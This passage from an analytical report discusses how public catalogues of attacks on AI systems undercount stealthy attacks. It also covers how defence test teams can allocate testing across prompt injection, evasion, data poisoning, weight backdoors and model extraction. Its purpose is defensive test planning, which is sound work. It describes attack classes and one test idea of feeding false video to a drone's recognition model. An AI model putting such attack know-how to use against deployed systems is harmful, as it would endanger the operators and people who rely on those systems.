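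Researchers who predict which software flaws attackers will exploit have a similar problem, because a flaw with no reported exploit may still have one. In *Expected Exploitability* (2022), Octavian Suciu and colleagues point out that exploits are missing from the data unevenly, because the available evidence covers some kinds of flaw better than others. They trained their model to allow for this. Software security has detailed descriptions of a very large number of flaws to learn from, but most entries in the AI Incident Database have only basic details. For now, the method is therefore more useful for choosing which old cases to re-examine than for counting attacks.

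### When to give an estimate

Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for combining imperfect sources and deciding whether they justify any estimate. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods and grades the evidence for each.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
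|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Official reports of 537 crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | About 57 million miles driven by such vehicles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025 |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, for which the team had no expert range |
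| 4 | No estimate | Data breaches at large financial firms after cyberattacks that used AI |

In the vehicle example, crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. To test such a conclusion, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges, discards any value for harm below the number of recorded cases, and counts how often each conclusion holds. For the vehicles, this gave a 91 per cent probability that use had grown while crashes per mile had fallen. The overall grade is that of the weaker estimate, so good data on harm can't make up for poor data on exposure.

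The analyst gives no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if they can't agree on a range. The team also gave no estimate for the financial firms, although it had some figures. In one annual survey of security incidents, confirmed breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Publishing the fall as a trend would have been misleading, because the survey's contributors change from year to year and most of the breaches had no firm size recorded.

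The decoy data supports a modest estimate by this procedure. Elzer and colleagues report that Shodan lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. If each attracts an attempt to make it download a model about every four days, as the decoys did, there are around 5,000 such attempts a day. The rates for the university and cloud decoys give a range of about 2,600 to 7,300. This is Tier 2 evidence from two networks, and many of the attempts used made-up model names to test whether the server would respond. But the range is narrow, and it shows that a catalogue of 18 incidents can contain only a small fraction of routine attempts.

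Analysts cannot yet estimate how many models have backdoors in their weights, but testing scanners on planted backdoors could change that. If a scanner found 30 per cent of realistic planted backdoors in a blind test, and then found none in 100,000 public models, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 models with similar backdoors among them. The limit would not apply to models that companies or armed forces keep private, unless their owners ran the same test.

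## What test planners can and cannot infer from the record

A defence test team can't try every attack, and it has to choose which ones to try before anyone has good estimates of how often they occur. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes to the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. The same properties make it risky to generalise from one test to another, since a model that recognises a vehicle under one disguise may miss it under another.

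### How American testers choose attacks

*DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) contains the main rules for cyber tests during the development of all Department of War systems, with or without AI. (The Department of Defense began using the name Department of War in 2025.) A working group first lists the ways someone could reach a system, including its communications, software, hardware, suppliers and users. For AI components, the group should consider model extraction and poisoning of the training data or the model's parameters. It then identifies the functions critical to the mission and collects intelligence on adversaries' means, opportunity and motive.

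The next step is a wargame in which defenders, operators, design engineers and people playing the attacker trace the paths an attacker could take and judge how each would affect the mission. The Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes one way to run it. The group ranks the risks and uses the ranking to decide what to test first.

The test plan must include all relevant techniques that threat actors use, drawn from public, commercial and intelligence sources. It must also cover the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. A team can identify dangerous ones by working out what the adversary is able to do, so the second requirement justifies testing an attack that nobody has recorded.

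The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets separate rules for AI in operational tests, which check whether a system works in realistic conditions. Tests of whether a system would survive an attack must include data poisoning, interrogation (querying a model to get information out of it), evasion and extraction. The requirement doesn't rank the four or weight them by how often attackers use them. However, the glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is a routine part of data analysis. A team that took this definition literally might never test whether an enemy could copy the model.

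The 2024 manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature. It requires tests of poisoning and evasion, but the exclusion leaves out most of the systems open to prompt injection, the attack that researchers demonstrate most often in ATLAS.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also starts from the AI system. It advises organisations to get a threat model from the system's developer and use it to assess threats and plan defences. This is sensible because the developer knows the system best, but it may leave out attacks it has never heard of.

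### The role of public catalogues

Defence officials use catalogues mainly as lists of possible attacks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) matches threats to the stages of an AI system's life and recommends security controls for each. It draws on interviews with the department's experts and on its compilers' analysis, but by its own account it "heavily relies on ATLAS". MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a framework for choosing and assessing security controls, also builds on ATLAS, together with American government standards.

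ATLAS contains more exercises than incidents, but this hardly matters when planners use it to list possible attacks, because the list needs variety and researchers supply plenty of it. However, an attack missing from ATLAS may also be missing from every document based on it. The tailoring guide and *SAFE-AI* both depend on ATLAS, so a planner who compared them might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

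Intelligence reports can fill some of the gaps in the public record. An agency may know of an unpublicized attack on a military system, or of an enemy's plans for one. But agencies watch some countries more closely than others, and they can't report an attack that neither they nor the victim noticed.

### Inferences the record supports

One well-documented incident is enough to show that an attack is practical outside a laboratory. The Shanghai tax fraud showed that ordinary criminals have the skill to get past a face check with a moving image. A planner should still read the original reports before relying on the details, since two catalogues misreported the sum involved.

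The record also gives lower bounds on the number of attacks. The incidents in ATLAS establish at least 16, excluding the Clearview discovery and the deepfake tool with no known victim. The true minimum is far higher, because a single entry can cover several campaigns or a hundred phishing pages. A lower bound can justify only an increase in spending on tests of an attack.

The sequence of steps in a real attack is perhaps the most useful part of the record, because a team can turn it into a test script. A team testing a drone could adapt the virtual camera from the Shanghai fraud by inserting false video between the drone's camera and the recognition model. This would show whether the system checks that its images come from its own sensor. A team that thought only about disguised vehicles might not try this. The test's value doesn't depend on how often criminals use virtual cameras.

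MITRE is helping teams reuse recorded attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and software for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Ready-made scripts save a lot of work, but a busy team may be tempted to test only the attacks that have scripts.

Some trends are sound, such as the rise in malicious injections on the web that Google found between two searches using the same method. Others reflect how analysts dated their cases. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026), a study of 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare, reports that techniques for initial access, the first step into a victim's network, fell from 9.0 per cent of observed technique use to zero between 2017 and 2024.

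Rahi and colleagues acknowledge that quieter attacks produce fewer reports, but the decline they found in initial access techniques may also come from their method. They dated each technique by when MITRE created its entry for the earliest attacker or campaign linked to that technique. If a technique counted only in that year, the study would soon have run out of its 15 initial access techniques, and the count would have fallen even if attackers kept using them. Attackers can't have stopped breaking in, so a hospital that cut its tests of break-ins because of this trend would be making a serious mistake.

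### Inferences it does not support

Planners can't infer from the record how likely their own system is to be attacked. Even a correct average rate could be badly wrong for a particular system, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 10,000 vision systems are in use and attackers try to evade 100 of them in a year, an average of 1 per cent. If 20 of the systems belong to an army at war and the enemy attacks all of them, the rate is 100 per cent for the army's systems and about 0.8 per cent for the rest.

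Evidence from a planner's own sector can help, if it exists. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) suggests five things to consider when scoping tests: business priorities, tolerance for risk, the most prevalent threats in the sector, legal obligations and the system's design. A bank may have enough reports from other banks to get some idea of which threats are most prevalent. A team testing a military sensor has no public cases, so it has to rely on the other four considerations and on intelligence.

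Attack rates from public chatbots can't stand in for attack rates on military systems. Millions of people can type into a chatbot, and many try to break its rules for fun. Few people can put anything in front of a military sensor, but those who can may have months to prepare and lives at stake. Attacks on the sensor are therefore less common but more serious, and the chatbot data doesn't show how to adjust for either difference. Attack methods may not carry over either. A model that only sorts images into types of vehicle can't follow written instructions, so prompt injection won't work on it. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is much more like a public chatbot, so a team testing it can borrow attack methods from the public record, but still not the rates.

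Planners also shouldn't divide a test budget according to how often each technique appears in the record. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites an analysis of 500 attacks in which 53.6 per cent targeted the model, 35.2 per cent the data and 11.2 per cent the deployed system. The paper gives the source as an ATLAS dataset, but ATLAS had only 68 case studies in July 2026, so the 500 attacks can't all be its cases. Without knowing who collected the attacks and how, a planner can't tell whether the percentages reflect attackers' habits, researchers' interests or the wording of a search.

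The absence of recorded cases is not a good reason to drop an attack from a test plan. Better reasons are that the system has no component the attack could work on, that no plausible attacker could get the necessary access, or that a successful attack would do no harm. A team can check all three by examining its own system and its likely attackers.

### Planning by technique maturity

ATLAS users can filter techniques by maturity label, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise threats. A planner with little time might select only "Realized" techniques because attackers have used them. That filter would exclude every technique known only from exercises or laboratory research, however well it worked there. If MITRE applies its definitions strictly, the filter would exclude planting a backdoor in a model's weights, since no incident in ATLAS involves one.

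Stealthy techniques would suffer most. If attackers use a technique n times, and each use has an independent chance π of becoming public, the chance that at least one does, which is enough for the top label, is

1 − (1 − π)^n

| π | After 20 uses | After 200 uses | After 2,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.005 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 18% | 86% |

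A conspicuous technique that attackers have used 20 times is much more likely to pass the filter than a stealthy one they have used 200 times. Exercises can't correct this because the filter excludes them.

A technique also keeps the label even if every developer has since fixed the weakness. A "Realized only" plan could include obsolete attacks while leaving out current ones.

The labels are more useful for estimating how much work a test will take. For a "Realized" technique, the team may be able to follow the steps of an incident. For a "Demonstrated" one, it can start from an exercise on a realistic system. A technique that is only "Feasible" may need weeks of research before the team can try it on military hardware, so the schedule should allow for that.

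### Dividing 100 test days

In the invented year of attacks described earlier, prompt injection, evasion and poisoning made up 40, 40 and 20 per cent of attacks but about 95, 5 and 0.5 per cent of published cases. If a team had 100 days to test a system open to all three and divided them in proportion to published cases, poisoning would get half a day, which is barely enough to set up the equipment.

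A second plan gives each class at least 20 days and divides the remaining 40 according to the harm a successful attack would do, with half of them going to evasion. To compare the plans, we assume that the system has one serious weakness to each class of attack, and that testers have a 5 per cent chance of finding it on each day they spend on that class. The chance of finding it within d days is then 1 − 0.95^d.

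| Class | Days, following the record | Chance of finding the weakness | Days, with a minimum of 20 | Chance of finding the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 94.8 | 99% | 30 | 79% |
| Evasion | 4.7 | 21% | 40 | 87% |
| Poisoning | 0.5 | 2% | 30 | 79% |

The second plan is better partly because of diminishing returns. The first day on poisoning adds five percentage points to the chance of finding that weakness, while the 95th day on prompt injection would add only 0.04 percentage points to the chance of finding that one.

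The minimum is a disadvantage if the record happens to be right. The next table gives the share of all attacks that would exploit a weakness the tests missed.

| | Plan that follows the record | Plan with a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| If published shares match the true shares | 5% | 21% |
| If the true shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent | 51% | 18% |

The minimum gives up some protection if the record is accurate, but avoids a much larger failure if it isn't. A planner with good evidence that π was similar for all three classes could reasonably follow the record, but nobody has such evidence for attacks on AI.

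The assumption that a day is equally productive for every class overstates what a day of testing for poisoning would find. If a backdoor has a rare trigger, a team could spend all 30 days trying ordinary inputs and find nothing. It would do better to examine the training data, check who supplied it, and run a scanner on the weights. For operational tests, the Department of Defense requires programme managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, which makes these checks easier.

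Planners also have to decide how to respond when a case is published. If each attack has probability π of being published, one published case implies an average of 1 ÷ π attacks, but the actual number could differ widely from that average by chance.

| π | Attacks implied by one published case | Range compatible with one case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 to about 55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 3 to 560 |
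| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 25 to 5,600 |

One prompt injection and one poisoning attack made public in the same year can represent very different numbers of attacks, even though they look equally important in a catalogue. If π is 0.1 for prompt injection and 0.001 for poisoning, the best estimates of the actual totals are 10 prompt injections and 1,000 poisoning attacks. The ranges around these estimates overlap, so a planner can't be certain that poisoning is more common. But a first public poisoning case should still change the test plan much more than another prompt injection would.

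### Planning from the attacker's position

Instead of counting cases, test planners can ask what an attacker could do. The Department of War's rules already require this when they call for intelligence on means, opportunity and motive. For a drone with a model that recognises vehicles, the first stage of the analysis might look like this.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Who might have it | What success would do |
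|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with paint or covers | A vehicle in view of the drone | Any opposing force | Hide one vehicle or a few |
| Model extraction | A captured drone or a stolen copy of its software | An opposing force or its spies | Let the enemy test disguises in private |
| Poisoning or a backdoor | The training images, or someone at a supplier | A state with time and money | Hide every vehicle with a chosen mark from every drone |
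| Prompt injection | Text in view of a model that can follow instructions | Nobody, if the model only sorts images | Depends on what else the model controls |

None of these entries requires a recorded case. The table also shows how attacks depend on one another. An enemy that can extract the model from a captured drone can develop better disguises, so a team should test evasion both with and without giving the attacker a copy of the model.

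Capability alone doesn't make an attack likely. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that attacks designed to hide objects from AI posed less risk to defence systems than academic research implied. Attackers would need to know a great deal about the target and might have no practical way to deliver the attack. Cheaper methods that didn't exploit the model often worked better. For example, an enemy could hide a vehicle under a tarpaulin instead of computing a pattern to disguise it from the model.

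RAND's argument that some attacks are rare is strong because it rests on what attackers would have to do, so it would hold even if the public record were empty. Parts of it may have become outdated since 2022, though. Anthropic's account of hackers stealing a drone vision system's development kit shows one way to get the necessary knowledge, and fooling the model may become more worthwhile as armies rely more on automatic recognition. A planner could reuse RAND's questions about knowledge, delivery and cheaper alternatives without assuming that the answers are the same today.

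DARPA, the American defence research agency, is trying to answer such questions by experiment. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a model red team to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems, combining attacks on AI with physical, cyber and electronic warfare methods. The combination matters because a disguise that fails on its own may work when the enemy also jams a drone's other sensors. Such a team can measure how much time, access and equipment an attack takes. It can't show how often enemies attempt the attack, but it would give planners much better grounds for judging whether enemies could carry it out.

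Planning from capability also has biases. Wargame participants tend to think of attacks they have read about, so the public record can shape the results even when nobody consults it. Intelligence on motive is often limited. Two competent teams could produce different tables for the same drone, and there may be no way to tell which was right before an attack occurs.

### The worst-case objection

A team that tries to test everything an enemy could conceivably do will never finish. Test teams are scarce, and work on exotic attacks takes time away from testing for stolen passwords. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* (Shank and Nahorney, 2026) similarly argues that red teams in conventional security should match their work to how often real attackers use each technique, and warns against impressive demonstrations of attacks that nobody carries out.

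Shank and Nahorney's evidence comes from incidents that Expel, a security monitoring company, handled for its customers. Cloud infrastructure incidents made up only 2.5 per cent of the total, but red teams accounted for 32.2 per cent of them. In the cloud, Expel saw lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) in red team exercises but never in real attacks. On laptops and other endpoints, red teams went after passwords more often than real attackers did, by 17 percentage points. Shank and Nahorney blame incentives, since customers tend to judge a red team by whether it gets in.

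The point about incentives is a good one, and it applies to exercises against AI too. The method also makes sense for a company that faces common criminals and has sensors that detect most of what they do. But Expel's data includes only activity that triggered an alert. A real attacker who moved between cloud machines without triggering one would be missing from the comparison, and Expel would wrongly advise its customers to test lateral movement less. This problem is much worse for evasion and backdoors, which trigger few or no alerts.

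A team can narrow the list of attacks without relying on how often each one appears in the record. It can rule out attacks that need access no plausible attacker has, or whose result an attacker could get more easily another way. It can also start by testing a step that an attack depends on. If checks on the training data show that no outsider could have contributed to it, the team can drop poisoning by outsiders and concentrate on suppliers and staff. The team should record why it dropped each attack so that someone can reconsider the decision when the facts change.

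For the attacks that remain, a break-even calculation gives a stopping point. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding and fixing a weakness that could otherwise lead to a loss of $100 million. The test pays for itself if the probability p that an enemy would exploit the weakness satisfies

p × 0.5 × $100 million > $200,000, so p > 0.4%

The planner only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.4 per cent. A backdoor that could disable a whole fleet might pass this test easily, while an elaborate disguise for a single truck might not. These figures are invented, and real losses in war are hard to express in money. Any disaster can also pass if someone imagines it to be large enough, so a planner should apply the limits on access and cost first.

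### Giving priority to attacks that are hard to detect

A planner who keeps using recorded cases could at least allow for differences in detection, as Rahi and colleagues did for hospitals. For each of 333 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK, they counted how many of their 44 groups, malware families and campaigns had used it and how many types of data ATT&CK listed for detecting it.

| Tier | Rule | Techniques |
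|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate | Ten or more users, or six or more if ATT&CK lists no more than two types of data, or a link to flaws exploited by ransomware | 42 |
| 2, strategic | Three to nine users | 103 |
| 3, contextual | The rest | 188 |

The second part of the Tier 1 rule is useful. Deleting files to hide an intrusion had nine recorded users, too few to reach the top tier on numbers alone. It reached that tier because it also had only two types of data. Rahi and colleagues set these priorities for building detection tools, but a test team could rank attacks the same way.

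The correction is small, however. Lowering the threshold from ten users to six for a technique that is hard to detect has the same effect as multiplying its recorded users by about 1.7, but π differed between classes by a factor of up to 100 in the invented year of attacks. A technique with no recorded users stays in the bottom tier however hard it is to detect.

None of the study's 21 techniques for reconnaissance, in which attackers study a target before breaking in, reached the scheme's top two tiers, even though ATT&CK lists an average of only 0.67 types of data for each, fewer than for any other tactic. Reconnaissance leaves few traces to report, so Rahi and colleagues rightly warn defenders not to read its low ranking as a sign that it matters less. But a hospital that followed the tiers mechanically would still put reconnaissance last.

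The published list also has errors that a hospital should correct before using it. It puts stealing passwords from a Windows computer's memory in Tier 1, but with eight users, seven types of data and no link to exploited flaws, the technique meets none of the three criteria. For controlling malware through ordinary web traffic, the study gives eight users in one place and 14 in another.

Rahi and colleagues extend their results to AI systems in hospitals, partly by using 33 links that MITRE has published between ATT&CK and ATLAS. They conclude that hospitals need no separate AI detection programme for the Tier 1 techniques, though they still recommend controls on models and data. This conclusion follows from their choice to study conventional hacking techniques, which conventional detection covers. That choice also meant they couldn't give a high rank to an altered medical scan that misleads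 a diagnostic model.

A defence team could adapt the scheme by replacing the count of data types with the detection rate it measures when it plants attacks. It could also test any attack with no recorded cases if a plausible enemy has the access needed to carry it out, success would damage the mission, and defenders find fewer than, say, one in ten planted attempts.
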